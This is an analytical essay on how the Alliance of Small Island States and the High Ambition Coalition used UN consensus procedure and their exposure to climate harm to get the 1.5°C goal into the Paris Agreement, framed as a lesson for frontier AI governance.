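# Small island states and the High Ambition Coalition in the climate talks, and what their record implies for frontier AI rules

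## Small island states and how the UN climate talks decide

Almost every state negotiates over global warming under the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, a treaty governments signed in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Its 198 parties meet once a year in a conference of the parties, or COP. Two later treaties, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015, build on the convention. All parties take part on equal formal terms, so Tuvalu sits in the same plenary as China and the United States.

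Small island states have had far more effect in that plenary than their size would suggest. The 39 that negotiate together as the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) hold about 1% of the world's people and emit less than 1% of its greenhouse gases, so changing their own emissions would not alter the climate. Together with the least developed countries and the High Ambition Coalition, an informal alliance that the Marshall Islands and others convened in 2015, they got the 1.5°C goal into the Paris Agreement and later added a fund for climate losses to the UN regime.

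Many states are now in a similar position on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They own few of the chips and data centres that such models need, but the models will still affect them. The lessons these states can draw from the islands' record depend on where the islands' influence came from, and much of it came from the way the climate talks reach decisions.

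### The negotiating groups

AOSIS dates from the Second World Climate Conference in Geneva in 1990, according to the United Nations' *Bureau of the AOSIS*. Its members lie in the Caribbean, the Pacific, the Indian Ocean and off Africa, and a few, such as Belize and Guyana, are low-lying coastal states. *The key players* (2023), a factsheet from SPREP, the Pacific islands' environment agency, lists 39 full members and five observers. Some accounts give AOSIS 44 members, probably because they count the observers.

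AOSIS has no fixed budget, permanent secretariat or formal charter (Wilkinson and Gmeiner, 2025, *Why small, climate-vulnerable island states punch well above their weight*). It does have some staff, including a media adviser, a finance officer and several policy advisers (AOSIS, *About Us*). The chair rotates among governments that are thinly staffed. Grenada, which held it from 2009 to 2011, had eight diplomatic missions worldwide a few years later. At a COP, where dozens of meetings run in parallel, small delegations limit what island states can follow, a handicap that the Observatoire du multilatéralisme notes in its work on loss and damage.

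Four other groupings matter here. The LDC Group consists of the states that the UN lists as least developed, of which there were 44 in 2025. The Group of 77 and China (G77), formed in 1964, is the general bloc of developing countries and now has 136 members in the climate talks. Brazil, South Africa, India and China have coordinated as BASIC since 2009. The Climate Vulnerable Forum is a looser body of countries exposed to climate change and is not one of the 16 official negotiating groups. VOA, the American broadcaster, counted 58 members with a combined population of 1.5 billion around the time of the 2023 COP.

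These memberships overlap heavily. Seven states belong to both AOSIS and the LDC Group, according to lists published by the convention's secretariat (UNFCCC, 2025): Comoros, Guinea-Bissau, Haiti, Kiribati, Solomon Islands, Timor-Leste and Tuvalu. All AOSIS members except Niue, Palau and Tuvalu also negotiate in the G77, alongside Saudi Arabia and all the BASIC countries. Comoros belongs to five groups, since it is also in the African Group and the Arab States.

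The G77 therefore gives the islands' positions much more weight, but within it they have to compromise with major emitters and oil exporters before the formal bargaining begins. Carruthers, Grey and colleagues (2020), in *Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS)*, credit close cooperation with the G77 for the adaptation bodies that the islands won in 2010. G77 members' interests diverge on emission cuts. At the Copenhagen COP in 2009, the least developed countries quarrelled openly with BASIC, although both belonged to the G77, according to Dialogue Earth.

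AOSIS is not always united. *AOSIS in the UNFCCC negotiations* (Betzold, Castro and Weiler) links changes in the group's cohesion to the growing number of agenda items and rival groups. *'Antalya Pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) reports that at COP31 in Antalya in November 2026, some AOSIS members joined the EU in demanding a text on fossil fuels, while others went to the presidency to resist it. The article relies on unnamed sources and is hostile to the EU, but nothing in AOSIS's structure would prevent such a split.

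### Consensus by default

The COP decides by consensus because its members never agreed on another rule. The Convention required the first COP, in Berlin in 1995, to adopt rules of procedure by consensus. The secretariat drafted a text on the usual UN model, under which parties would seek consensus but could decide by a two-thirds majority if every effort to reach it failed.

Depledge (2024), in *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations*, describes how this routine provision, draft rule 42, failed. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and other members of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, insisted on consensus for all substantive decisions. Lobbyists with links to fossil fuel and car companies advised them, passing notes to delegates in the hall until the chair, Raúl Estrada Oyuela of Argentina, barred anyone without a government badge from the floor. AOSIS and Germany had already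 tabled draft protocols with binding emission targets for developed countries, and the exporters wanted a consensus rule so they could block any such protocol.

Donor countries, chiefly the United States and France, were also an obstacle. They wanted decisions on money made by consensus, while developing countries wanted them put to a vote. OPEC then proposed a three-quarters vote on everything, including finance, which developing countries liked but donors could never accept. Depledge reports that this was described as a "tactical move", and it succeeded in blocking agreement.

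Each COP since has applied the draft rules as if it had adopted them, except rule 42. UNFCCC's *Adoption of the Rules of Procedure* (1996) prints the rival versions of that rule in square brackets, the UN's mark for text that parties have not agreed. Alternative A allows the two-thirds vote as a last resort, while Alternative B requires consensus on substance and a two-thirds vote on finance. Consultations at COP30 in Belém, nearly thirty years later, again ended without agreement, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 20 November 2025* (2025) recorded.

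Parties can still vote in a few cases. They may elect officers by vote, overturn a chair's ruling on a point of order by simple majority, and amend the Convention or the Paris Agreement by a three-quarters majority. In 1995 they chose Bonn to host the secretariat by what amounted to a secret ballot, though Estrada called it an "informal confidential survey".

No rule defines consensus. In UN practice it means that nobody has stated an objection. The chair looks round the hall and, hearing none, brings down the gavel. Problems arise when someone does object. Most of the cases below come from Depledge. The last comes from the Hindustan Times' *No deal* and National Herald's *COP31 deadlock renews calls to reform UN climate summit decision-making*.

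| COP | Who objected | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen, 2009 | Six countries | The COP did not formally adopt the Copenhagen Accord |
| Cancún, 2010 | Bolivia | The president gavelled the Cancún Agreements through |
| Doha, 2012 | Russia, with support from Belarus and Ukraine | The president ignored Russia's request to speak and gavelled through an amendment to the Kyoto Protocol |
| Paris, 2015 | Nicaragua, which asked for the floor | The president gavelled the Paris Agreement through without acknowledging the request |
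| Katowice, 2018 | Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States | Text welcoming a scientific report on 1.5°C fell |
| Glasgow, 2021 | Mainly China, India and South Africa | The "phaseout" of coal became a "phase down" |
| Antalya, 2026 | The EU, the UK, Norway, Panama, several island states and others | The president declared that there was no consensus |

Cancún is the clearest case of a chair overriding a single state. Bolivia told the closing plenary that it rejected both texts, so no consensus existed. Its delegate argued that the meeting could only "take note" of them, according to running notes published by the Green Party of Canada. The Third World Network (2010) reports that some delegations asked the president, Patricia Espinosa of Mexico, to let Bolivia voice its concerns, while many wanted the texts adopted unchanged. Espinosa answered that consensus did not mean unanimity and that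 no single delegation had a right of veto, and she gavelled both decisions through. Bolivia had the stronger argument under ordinary UN usage, but no other delegation backed it. Norway said afterwards that many in the hall shared Bolivia's concerns, but that these could wait for later years.

Russia was also overruled in the plenary, at Doha, but it had means of retaliation that Bolivia lacked. The next June it demanded a full review of how the talks take decisions, and the dispute over this demand blocked the work of one of the Convention's two standing subsidiary bodies for an entire session.

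So the strength of a veto depends on how many states support it, what they can do afterwards, and how willing the chair is to overrule them. Seven cases are too few to weigh these factors against each other. The six objectors at Copenhagen prevailed, while Russia and two supporters at Doha did not. Still, a small state that objects alone can expect to be overruled, whereas a chair could not plausibly declare consensus over the stated objection of 39 governments. Forming AOSIS therefore gave the islands a much stronger veto than each had alone.

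AOSIS and the LDC Group could also threaten, at least on paper, to block decisions by walking out. Draft rule 31 requires two thirds of the parties, 132 of 198, to be present for any decision. The two groups together have 76 members, and if all of them left the hall, 122 parties would remain, ten short of a quorum.

A government can use its veto to block a text but not to get one adopted. This limit matters most to the island states, because the seas keep rising while there is no agreement, whereas an oil exporter that blocks a decision preserves a situation that suits it. An island state's refusal has force only when other governments want the agreement badly enough to make concessions for its consent.

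This helps to explain why islands have been among those pressing for voting. Papua New Guinea, a member of AOSIS, called for it at Cancún, and in 2011 it joined Mexico in proposing to write a last-resort vote into the Convention itself. The Associated Press (2011) reported that the threshold would have been 75% of those voting. Because the Convention allows amendment by a three-quarters vote, the plan avoided the need for consensus on the rules of procedure. However, it would have bound only the states that ratified it, and it never gathered enough support. According to Goodfellow (2026) in *The COP we need*, a blog that campaigns for reform, Tuvalu asked for a working group on voting options at COP31, while the older proposal stayed on hold. Chris Bowen, the Australian minister who led the negotiations there, complained that changing consensus itself takes consensus, though this is true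 only of the rules of procedure and not of the Convention.

Voting would help the islands less clearly than the campaign for it suggests. Under a two-thirds rule, with every party voting, 67 votes would block a decision. AOSIS has 39 members, so it would lose its veto unless the least developed countries or others voted with it. The G77's 136 members could pass any decision they all agreed on. The islands' gain would be that the oil exporters, which also have fewer than 67 votes, would lose their veto too.

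Defenders of consensus add that votes do not cut emissions. Indu Murthy, an Indian climate researcher quoted in National Herald, warns that states that keep losing votes may leave. Simon Stiell, the UN climate chief, points to Paris as proof that consensus can work, though he conceded after Antalya that the system had fallen short. Depledge accepts that the lack of voting did not prevent the Kyoto Protocol or the Paris Agreement, but she complains that a handful of objectors have weakened or postponed many smaller decisions.

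### Power that comes from harm

Procedure explains how the islands could block decisions, but not why larger states would take up their demands. The idea of affected-party power helps explain that. It is the influence a state has over a rule because the regulated activity harms the state, not because the state carries out the activity.

Structural power, by contrast, comes from wealth, military strength or a large share in the activity itself. Other governments must bargain with China, for example, because it can alter the climate by changing its own power stations. Negotiating skill is a third source of influence. Good lawyers, early drafts and a sense of timing help a state whether or not the sea is rising around it. Affected-party power is the influence the islands have that a group with the same size, income and diplomats would lack if it were not exposed to climate change. That comparison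 is hypothetical, and the islands' diplomats became skilled largely because their countries were in danger, so any division of the credit is rough.

The draft rules come close to a pure case in how they fill the bureau, the committee of officers that steers each COP. Ten of its eleven seats go to the UN's five regional groups, and one is reserved for small island developing states because of their vulnerability. In 1995 OPEC responded by demanding a matching seat for countries that depend on fossil fuels, arguing in effect that climate policy would hurt them too. These countries settled for an informal understanding that they would always have a seat through one of the regional groups. The definition above excludes their claim, because the threat to them comes from the rule rather than the activity. But any state can present itself as a victim, and those that stand to lose from a rule will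 usually do so.

Carola Betzold's *Borrowing power to influence international negotiations* (2010) examines how AOSIS used the harm its members faced to gain influence in the climate talks from 1990 to 1997. Betzold assumes that power largely determines the course and result of negotiations, but argues that weak parties can still have influence by drawing on sources of power outside themselves. She finds that AOSIS did this throughout the period and shaped the talks far more than would be expected from the distribution of power. The study covers one coalition over seven years, and because it compares AOSIS's influence with a low expectation, it does not show that the group got what it needed.

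Relying on others' influence is also risky, because they can withdraw their support. The G77 supported the islands on adaptation, but not on everything they wanted on emissions. Public attention is another form of support the islands can lose. Before Copenhagen, the government of the Maldives held an underwater cabinet meeting that drew the world's press, according to an essay in E-International Relations. The conference still produced no binding agreement.

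Four questions bring out how much of a result came from affected-party power, in the climate talks or anywhere else:

1. What did the affected states ask for? Without a specific demand there is nothing to measure the result against.
2. What could they withhold? It might be consent, a quorum, votes, or the legitimacy that others wanted for the agreement.
3. Which powerful parties needed them or backed them, and for what reasons of their own?
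4. What changed in text, in money and in conduct? A government can concede a phrase at almost no cost, and it can pledge money that it never pays.

At Cancún, Bolivia asked the plenary not to adopt two texts. It could withhold only its own consent, which no powerful party needed, and the plenary adopted both.

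## How the 1.5°C goal entered the Paris Agreement

The islands wanted governments to keep global warming below 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels, and they held to that number from 2008 until the Paris COP in December 2015. The United States and the EU preferred 2°C, an older figure that also began as a political choice. The EU's environment ministers, among them Germany's Angela Merkel, agreed in June 1996 that warming should not exceed 2°C, and EU heads of government confirmed this in 2005 and 2007, according to DeSmog (2022), a news site that covers climate politics.

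By 2009 the world had already warmed by about 0.8°C, so a 2°C limit left room for another 1.2°C. The islands were asking emitters to accept a 1.5°C limit, which left room for only 0.7°C, little more than half as much further warming.

### The demand at Copenhagen

*Why 1.5C matters*, an account by a participant in the talks, traces the islands' slogan to the 2008 Poznań COP, where the wording was "1.5 to survive". In August 2009, the 80 members of AOSIS and the LDC Group jointly called for a limit "as far below 1.5 degrees Celsius as possible" in a press release, *Small Islands and Least Developed Countries Join Forces on Climate Change* (AOSIS, 2009).

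The two groups attached a timetable under which industrialised countries would cut their emissions to at least 45% below 1990 levels by 2020, and global emissions would peak by 2015 and fall to 85% below 1990 levels by 2050. The industrialised countries' pledges at that point added up to cuts of 10 to 16%, which the groups expected to lead to more than 3°C of warming.

At the Copenhagen COP that December, the United States and China did not dispute that the islands faced harm, but this did not change their positions. Todd Stern, the chief American negotiator, told reporters that nobody had more legitimate concerns than AOSIS, but that its limit was "not in the realm of what we can agree to". He said governments could revise the 2°C limit later if the science justified it. China's vice foreign minister expressed great sympathy, then turned to the rich countries' failures under the Kyoto Protocol.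 *From Hawaii to Copenhagen* (2009), by Climate Pasifika, a Pacific media team at the conference, reports both remarks.

Tillman Thomas, the prime minister of Grenada, spoke for AOSIS on 16 December. Thomas (2009) asked for a legally binding agreement that would keep warming "well below 1.5 degrees", with the 45% emissions cuts and the 2015 emissions peak. He also asked for money to cover permanent loss and damage. He said over 100 countries had committed to this path.

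President Barack Obama spoke to Thomas that week, and journalists heard claims that the United States was pressing AOSIS to drop its 1.5°C goal. Dessima Williams, Grenada's UN ambassador and the chair of AOSIS, denied this to Climate Pasifika (2009). The draft text still contained both 1.5°C and 2°C, but Yvo de Boer, who then ran the UN climate secretariat, saw a growing consensus for "below two degrees".

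### A review in place of a limit

A handful of leaders negotiated the Copenhagen Accord among themselves on the final day, according to *15th Session of the Conference of the Parties*, a summary by the American think tank C2ES. They chose a warming limit of 2°C and called it "the scientific view" in the text (UNFCCC, *Copenhagen Accord*, 2009). This overstated the case because no full scientific assessment of a safe level of warming existed at the time, as the climate physicist Piers Forster points out in an article for the University of Leeds.

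The islands won a concession in the last paragraph of the Accord, where the leaders called for an assessment of the Accord by 2015. The assessment would consider "strengthening the long-term goal" in light of the science, including research on a rise of 1.5°C. Stern had offered something close to this a week earlier. The concession had no formal standing, because the COP took note of the Accord without adopting it.

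In 2010, the Cancún COP adopted the compromise in one of the two decisions that its president gavelled through over Bolivia's objection. The parties recognised the need to hold warming below 2°C and agreed to review periodically whether that goal was adequate. In the first review, from 2013 to 2015, they would consider strengthening the goal on the basis of "the best available scientific knowledge", and the decision again mentioned 1.5°C.

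The large emitters gave up little by agreeing to this, since they kept the 2°C goal and postponed the argument for five years. But the islands now had an official agenda item that included 1.5°C and had a closing date. In 2011 governments also made 2015 the deadline for a new climate treaty, so the review would finish just as they were drafting the treaty's goal.

### The Structured Expert Dialogue

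The Doha COP of 2012 set up the Structured Expert Dialogue to supply the review with science. It was a series of sessions where government delegates could question scientists directly. Most of the scientists came from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. Between June 2013 and February 2015, 53 experts gave 60 presentations, another 20 joined the discussions, and delegates asked about 260 questions. UNFCCC's *Report on the structured expert dialogue on the 2013–2015 review* (2015), by co-facilitators Andreas Fischlin of Switzerland and Zou Ji of China, sets out ten messages from the sessions.

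The mandate required Fischlin and Zou to report on whether the 2°C goal was adequate for the Convention's purpose of preventing dangerous human interference with the climate, and on the world's progress towards that goal. Progress was easier to judge. Emissions were rising faster than before, and the pledges governments had made around Cancún were more consistent with 3°C of warming than with 2°C.

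Adequacy was harder to assess, because physics does not determine what counts as dangerous. Chris Field of the IPCC told the opening session that any answer involves value judgements about which impacts people want to avoid, with what probability, in what kind of future world, and for whom. The experts therefore described the risks at different levels of warming and left governments to decide which were acceptable.

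They also explained how a temperature limit translates into emissions. Warming rises roughly in proportion to all the carbon dioxide people have ever emitted, so each limit implies a fixed carbon budget. Once emitters have used it up, net emissions have to be zero to hold the temperature there. At the emissions rate of the time, the remaining budget for 1.5°C would last only about six more years, according to Yeo (2015) in *In-depth*, an article for the news site Carbon Brief.

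For this reason, the available scenarios for 1.5°C assumed an overshoot, in which warming would pass the limit and then fall back below it by 2100 as people removed carbon dioxide from the air on a large scale. Fischlin and Zou reported this in May 2015, seven months before Paris, so delegates who had read their report knew that the islands' limit probably could not be met without first being exceeded.

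On safety, the two co-facilitators, Fischlin and Zou, sided largely with the islands. They rejected many governments' view of 2°C as a "guardrail", a line up to which everyone would be safe. The 0.85°C of warming to date was already causing harm beyond many people's capacity to adapt. At 2°C, the risks would be high or very high for coral reefs, Arctic sea ice and many poor people. The co-facilitators proposed treating 2°C as a "defence line", an upper limit that governments should defend stringently while aiming for less warming.

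They did not recommend replacing 2°C with 1.5°C. They wrote that the science on the lower limit was "less robust" and that the difference in impacts was hard to assess. They listed several likely benefits of the lower limit: most species could move fast enough to keep up with the changing climate, up to half of the coral reefs might survive, and sea level rise might stay below a metre. Against these they set higher costs, an earlier fall in energy demand and a heavier reliance on removing carbon dioxide, partly with energy crops that could compete with food for land. The IPCC's experts added that some of the necessary policies might slow the reduction of poverty.

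Given the uncertainty, Fischlin and Zou suggested that governments could take "a precautionary route" and keep warming "well below 2 °C". That would leave the 1.5°C option open for as long as possible.

### Opposition in Bonn and Paris

At the Bonn session of June 2015, governments first tried to decide what to do with the report. Some wanted a formal decision that the goal needed strengthening on the basis of 1.5°C. Rueanna Haynes of Trinidad and Tobago, who negotiated for AOSIS, told Yeo that the group took the dialogue's underlying message to be that 2°C was inadequate.

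Saudi Arabia led the opposition, with support from China and India. Its delegates raised procedural objections, including one about the legal status of paper versus digital documents. According to Yeo, few people in the talks believed these were the real reasons. Oil and gas made up about half of the Saudi economy, and a 1.5°C limit would leave more oil in the ground. China and India worried instead that stricter limits would restrict poorer countries' emissions while they were still developing.

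China argued that the parties had not agreed whether they were negotiating a decision, so there was no basis for going through a text line by line (Third World Network, 2015). Chiew (2015) noted in *2013-2015 review*, written for the same organisation, that some countries also warned against picking and choosing among the findings. That objection had some merit, since Fischlin and Zou had hedged their statements about 1.5°C and a bare call for the lower limit would have dropped the hedges.

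Two weeks of talks produced two sentences, which said that the Convention's two standing bodies "began their consideration" of the report and would continue it in Paris (UNFCCC, *The 2013–2015 review*, 2015). In the final moments, Saudi Arabia and China had the words "final and factual" struck from the official description of the report. Yeo reads this as a sign that they saw a definitive statement against 2°C as a threat. That seems right, since delegations rarely use the last minutes of a session to change how a report is described if they consider it harmless.

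Even sympathetic officials expected the islands to lose. Christiana Figueres, who had succeeded de Boer at the secretariat, thought it would be very difficult for countries to commit to a specific temperature. Fischlin advised supporters of 1.5°C not to press too hard, "because otherwise they lose it forever". He feared that states that considered the limit unfeasible would refuse to sign any treaty.

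Saudi Arabia, India and several other developing countries again blocked the review's conclusions in the first week of the Paris talks. *India and Saudi Arabia reject science for 1.5 degrees goal* (2015), an article on the news site SciDev.Net, described this as a severe setback, on the grounds that the COP can base decisions only on science it has officially accepted. The Philippines, speaking for the 33 countries then in the Climate Vulnerable Forum, rebuked the parties responsible.

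The defeat did not decide much, because the draft treaty that went into the second week still offered both 1.5°C and 2°C in brackets. More than 100 states backed the lower number. The oil exporters, trying to weaken the 1.5°C goal, argued that too little research existed on how to stay below it. Negotiators responded by adding to the draft a request that the IPCC report on 1.5°C before 2020, which led to much more research on the goal.

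Thomas had also claimed the support of 100 states in Copenhagen, but by Paris the group of supporters had changed. France, which held the conference presidency, and Germany now led a group of industrialised countries that favoured 1.5°C, and the High Ambition Coalition brought in others. *Why 1.5C matters* recalls fierce negotiations and gives the French presidency much of the credit. On 12 December 2015 the COP adopted a treaty that included the 1.5°C goal. It also closed the review with a short decision that repeated the treaty's wording on temperature.

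### What Article 2.1(a) requires

The aims of the Paris Agreement include holding the rise in the global average temperature to "well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels" and "pursuing efforts to limit the temperature increase to 1.5°C" (Article 2, paragraph 1(a)). In the same paragraph, the parties recognize that the lower limit would significantly reduce the risks and impacts of climate change.

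Article 2 speaks of "holding" warming below 2°C but only of "pursuing efforts" towards 1.5°C. The first wording requires a result, while a government can pursue efforts and still fall short. For this reason, Benjamin and Thomas (2019), in *1.5 To Stay Alive?*, call the 1.5°C part of the goal aspirational. The goal is also collective. Article 2 does not divide the remaining carbon budget among states, so it is hard to show that any one government's emissions breach the limit.

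Article 4 sets out the duties of individual states. Each party must prepare a national climate pledge, submit a new one every five years and take domestic measures aimed at achieving it. Each new pledge is supposed to go further than the last and to reflect the party's "highest possible ambition". However, each party chooses its own target, and the treaty does not oblige it to reach that target. A compliance committee can ask questions and offer help, but it cannot punish parties.

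Article 4 also sets the aim of balancing emissions against removals in the second half of this century. *Why 1.5C matters* argues that this would put the 1.5°C limit into practice. The wording is loose for that purpose, because a balance reached in 2095 would satisfy it but come decades too late for 1.5°C.

The phrase "pursuing efforts" still has some force. A government that plans for rising emissions up to 2050 will struggle to explain how it is pursuing efforts towards 1.5°C, and in 2025 the World Court found more meaning in the phrase than most governments had. Small states and campaigners also gained a number they could measure every pledge against. Sébastien Duyck, a researcher who followed the Bonn talks, had told Yeo that he expected the debate over the two limits to help anyone who wanted to question a country's ambition, though he did not expect it to change the talks radically.

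The treaty partly met the 2009 demand. Thomas had asked for "well below 1.5 degrees", but the negotiators attached "well below" to 2°C, the wording Fischlin and Zou had used. They also left out the timetable, so the treaty has no 45% cut for industrialised countries and no year for global emissions to peak.

### The IPCC report and the dispute at Katowice

When the COP adopted the treaty, it also invited the IPCC to produce a special report in 2018 on 1.5°C of warming. The report, published that October, found that human activity had warmed the world by about 1°C and that, at the current pace, warming would reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052. It also gave governments a detailed comparison of 1.5°C and 2°C of warming, which they had lacked in 2015.

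| IPCC finding, 2018 | 1.5°C | 2°C |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in carbon dioxide emissions by 2030, from 2010 | About 45% | About 25% |
| Net zero carbon dioxide emissions | Around 2050 | Around 2070 |
| Further decline of warm-water coral reefs | 70–90% | More than 99% |
| Arctic summers without sea ice | About one per century | At least one per decade |
| Rise in sea level by 2100 | 0.26–0.77 metres | About 0.1 metres more |

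The emission figures for 1.5°C apply to pathways with little or no overshoot. All of these pathways depend on removing between 100 billion and 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air over the 21st century.

In 2015 Fischlin and Zou thought that up to half of coral reefs might survive at 1.5°C. In its 2018 report, the IPCC expected only 10 to 30% to survive at 1.5°C, and almost none at 2°C. The limit would therefore protect less than the islands had hoped, but their case for it was stronger because the effects of 2°C were also worse than they had feared.

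At the Katowice COP in December 2018, AOSIS and many other states wanted the Convention's scientific body to "welcome" the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming. Saudi Arabia, the United States, Russia and Kuwait would agree only to "note" it. In UN drafting, "welcome" signals approval, while "note" only acknowledges that a document exists. The parties could not agree on either verb, so they did not adopt the text. At the end of the conference, they agreed to welcome the report's "timely completion" and invited one another to use the information in it.

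As in Paris, governments could still act on science that the exporters stopped the COP from endorsing. A week after the IPCC published its report, British ministers had asked their official climate advisers whether to tighten the country's 2050 target. In June 2019 Parliament changed the target from an 80% cut in emissions to net zero.

### Whether the number came from science

The islands' opponents often suggested that 1.5°C had no scientific basis, and the history gives them some support. In *A history of the 1.5°C target*, Cointe and Guillemot (2023) argue that the number began as a political demand inside the UN talks. The IPCC endorsed it only afterwards, in a special report that governments had requested. Cointe and Guillemot call this process "political calibration", meaning that climate science and climate politics depend on each other. Negotiators choose a target, scientists study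 what it would take to meet it, and their studies make it the standard reference.

Benjamin and Thomas agree that AOSIS led a long struggle for the 1.5°C goal, but say its place in the Paris Agreement "resulted mainly from" the expert dialogue.

The dates support Cointe and Guillemot's account of where the number came from, since AOSIS was demanding 1.5°C in 2008, five years before the dialogue's first session. Benjamin and Thomas have a better case on why it entered the treaty, though "mainly" is too strong. Fischlin and Zou had made it hard for anyone to keep claiming that 2°C was safe, and the treaty's wording resembles theirs. But they did not recommend 1.5°C, and Saudi Arabia and India had twice kept the dialogue's conclusions out of a decision before the COP agreed on the number. The support of France, Germany and other large economies probably mattered more than the dialogue.

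The 1.5°C limit's political origin does not in itself count against it. The 2°C target also had a political origin, and any such limit rests on the kind of value judgement that Field had described. The islands insisted that the people at greatest risk should have a say in that judgement.

Cointe and Guillemot point out that the target was close to unreachable when governments adopted it. Daily Sabah quotes Cointe asking how "an almost impossible target" became the point of reference for climate action. One reason is that the treaty's wording let governments accept the number without accepting the emission cuts it implied.

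### Projections, overshoot and conduct

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares governments' pledges with the Paris limits every year. Its *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projected warming of 2.8°C this century under current policies, and 2.3 to 2.5°C if governments carried out all their pledges. At the time of the Paris conference, the projections were 3 to 3.5°C.

The fall in these projections is the best evidence that the Paris Agreement changed what governments do, but it shows little about the effect of the 1.5°C goal itself. Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries became far cheaper in those years, and some of that would have happened under a treaty that mentioned only 2°C. UNEP also attributed about 0.1°C of the latest year's improvement to changes in its own methods, and expected the American withdrawal from the agreement to cancel out about another 0.1°C.

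National net zero laws show the influence of the 1.5°C goal more directly. Many governments have adopted 2050 as their target date, which is the date the IPCC gave for reaching net zero under a 1.5°C limit. A 2°C limit would have allowed about twenty more years. In Britain, the steps from the IPCC's report to the new target are well documented. But these laws are still promises, and governments can weaken them.

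Countries have so far acted on only a small part of what the islands won in the Paris Agreement's text. AOSIS and the LDC Group had asked for global emissions to peak by 2015, but annual greenhouse gas emissions grew from about 50 billion tonnes in 2010 to nearly 58 billion in 2024, rising 2.3% in 2024 alone. They might have risen faster without the 1.5°C goal, but nobody can measure that.

UNEP considers it very likely that the long-term average will pass 1.5°C within a decade, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called an overshoot inevitable in October 2025. The Economist's *The world is going to miss the totemic 1.5°C climate target* argues that the world needs to face up to this. In a commentary, the climate scientist Joeri Rogelj (2024) accepted that the window for staying below 1.5°C had all but closed, but argued that the limit stays in force after the world has passed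 it, as the level to which warming must return as quickly as possible.

AOSIS replies to its critics that 1.5°C was a safety limit, not a forecast. Its documents support this. In a 2009 release from a meeting of its leaders, the group was already warning that pledges put the world on course for 3°C or more of warming, which could destroy much of the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets. It asked for 1.5°C because it expected much worse. On this view, missing the limit is a failure by the emitters and does not change how much warming is dangerous.

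The reply is a good one, but an island cannot tell from it what to plan for. Fischlin and Zou warned in 2015 that many impacts are irreversible for centuries or longer, even if the temperature later falls. A reef that dies during the overshoot may not grow back, and the sea keeps rising long after the air stops warming. UNEP estimates that very fast emissions cuts from 2025 could hold the overshoot to about 0.3°C and bring warming back to 1.5°C by 2100. For low-lying states, the practical question has therefore become how high and how long the overshoot will be, and in 2026 governments fought over how to word it.

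## The High Ambition Coalition at Paris

The High Ambition Coalition first appeared in public on 9 December 2015, three days before the Paris COP adopted its treaty. Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, shared a stage with the EU's climate commissioner, the American envoy Todd Stern, Germany's environment minister, and ministers or negotiators from Angola, Colombia, Gambia, Mexico and Norway. They announced an informal alliance of over 90 states, as Hirsch describes in *The Role of Alliances in International Climate Policy after Paris* (2016).

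De Brum was 70 and had lost his seat in an election the week before. His country consists of coral atolls a few feet above sea level, and a storm had washed a boat up next to his living room. Three years earlier he and Stern had fought bitterly over compensation for climate losses, according to King (2015), who reported from Paris for the news site Climate Home.

### From Berlin to the final plenary

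The alliance grew out of private meetings that began in 2011. At the Durban COP that year, the EU, AOSIS and the LDC Group together persuaded other governments to accept the 2015 deadline for a new treaty. Connie Hedegaard, then the EU's climate commissioner, wanted to bring together ministers from ambitious countries across the usual blocs. The European Commission and Norway then convened them about twice a year and usually paid for the meetings. Brun, who took part as Norway's chief climate negotiator, gives this account in *Conference Diplomacy* (2016).

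On 17 May 2015, about a dozen of these governments met in Berlin. Besides the Commission and Norway, Brun lists Angola, Gambia, Germany, Grenada, the Marshall Islands, Mexico, Peru, Saint Lucia, Switzerland and the UK. Hedegaard's successor, Miguel Arias Cañete, also remembers Chile and Colombia attending. Mary Robinson, a UN climate envoy, had advised the organisers to include a developing country in the leadership, so they invited the Marshall Islands to co-chair. De Brum then took over as convener.

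The ministers met again in Paris on 20 July, in New York on 28 September and in Paris on 8 November. Between meetings, their officials looked for shared wording on the most disputed parts of the treaty. By November the ministers attending represented more than 80 countries, Arias Cañete said in *EU Climate Commissioner*, a speech he gave two days after the COP ended. Just before the November meeting, the United States asked to take part, which surprised him because it had shown little flexibility on the group's demands all year.

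On Sunday 6 December, halfway through the COP, the Americans joined members of the group for dinner. King reports that the diners were generally worried that the talks were drifting towards a weak deal. Stern came up with the name "High Ambition Coalition" that evening and used it with reporters the next day.

On 8 December the EU and 79 African, Caribbean and Pacific states jointly called for an ambitious treaty and agreed on its main elements. The American secretary of state, John Kerry, announced on 9 December that his country had joined the coalition. He also promised to double American grants for adaptation, then $400 million a year, by 2020. Hours before the announcement, the EU was still pressing Stern to accept tougher legal language as a condition of joining.

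Brazil followed within two days, and Canada, Australia, Japan and others also joined. The members walked into the final plenary together, each wearing a small piece of coconut husk prepared by two women in the Marshallese delegation.

### What the members asked for

Lists of the coalition's demands differ slightly from one member to another, but they had these points in common or nearly so.

| Demand | What governments agreed in Paris |
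|---|---|
| Firm recognition of the 1.5°C goal | "Pursuing efforts" towards 1.5°C |
| A clear path to a low-carbon economy, with deep cuts by mid-century | A peak in emissions as soon as possible, and net zero in the second half of the century |
| New national targets every five years, informed by a global review | Both, though the review assesses only collective progress |
| Common rules on transparency | One reporting system, with flexibility for developing countries |
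| Strong support for developing countries, including $100 billion a year | $100 billion a year as a floor for later finance |
| Strong, legally binding language | A binding duty to submit targets, but no duty to meet them |

Brun considers the result on temperature, targets and reviews very close to what the coalition wanted. One reason is that its members asked for things large emitters could accept. Unlike the 2009 demands of AOSIS and the LDC Group, the coalition's list contained no figure for any country's emissions.

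### How the coalition isolated its opponents

The 1992 Convention divided countries into two groups and gave the industrialised group much heavier duties to cut emissions. Governments never updated the division, although the industrialised countries' share of global emissions fell from more than half in the 1990s to about a third by 2015. This was disastrous for the Marshall Islands, because the atolls had little future if China and India did nothing about their growing emissions.

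Some large developing countries wanted a limited treaty that offered little guidance on future cuts. They could defend this position because their bloc included many poor countries with little capacity to do more. That became much harder once Gambia, Saint Lucia and the Marshall Islands loudly asked for a strong treaty. No government wanted to look unwilling when the debate was now, as Arias Cañete put it, about "the willing versus the unwilling".

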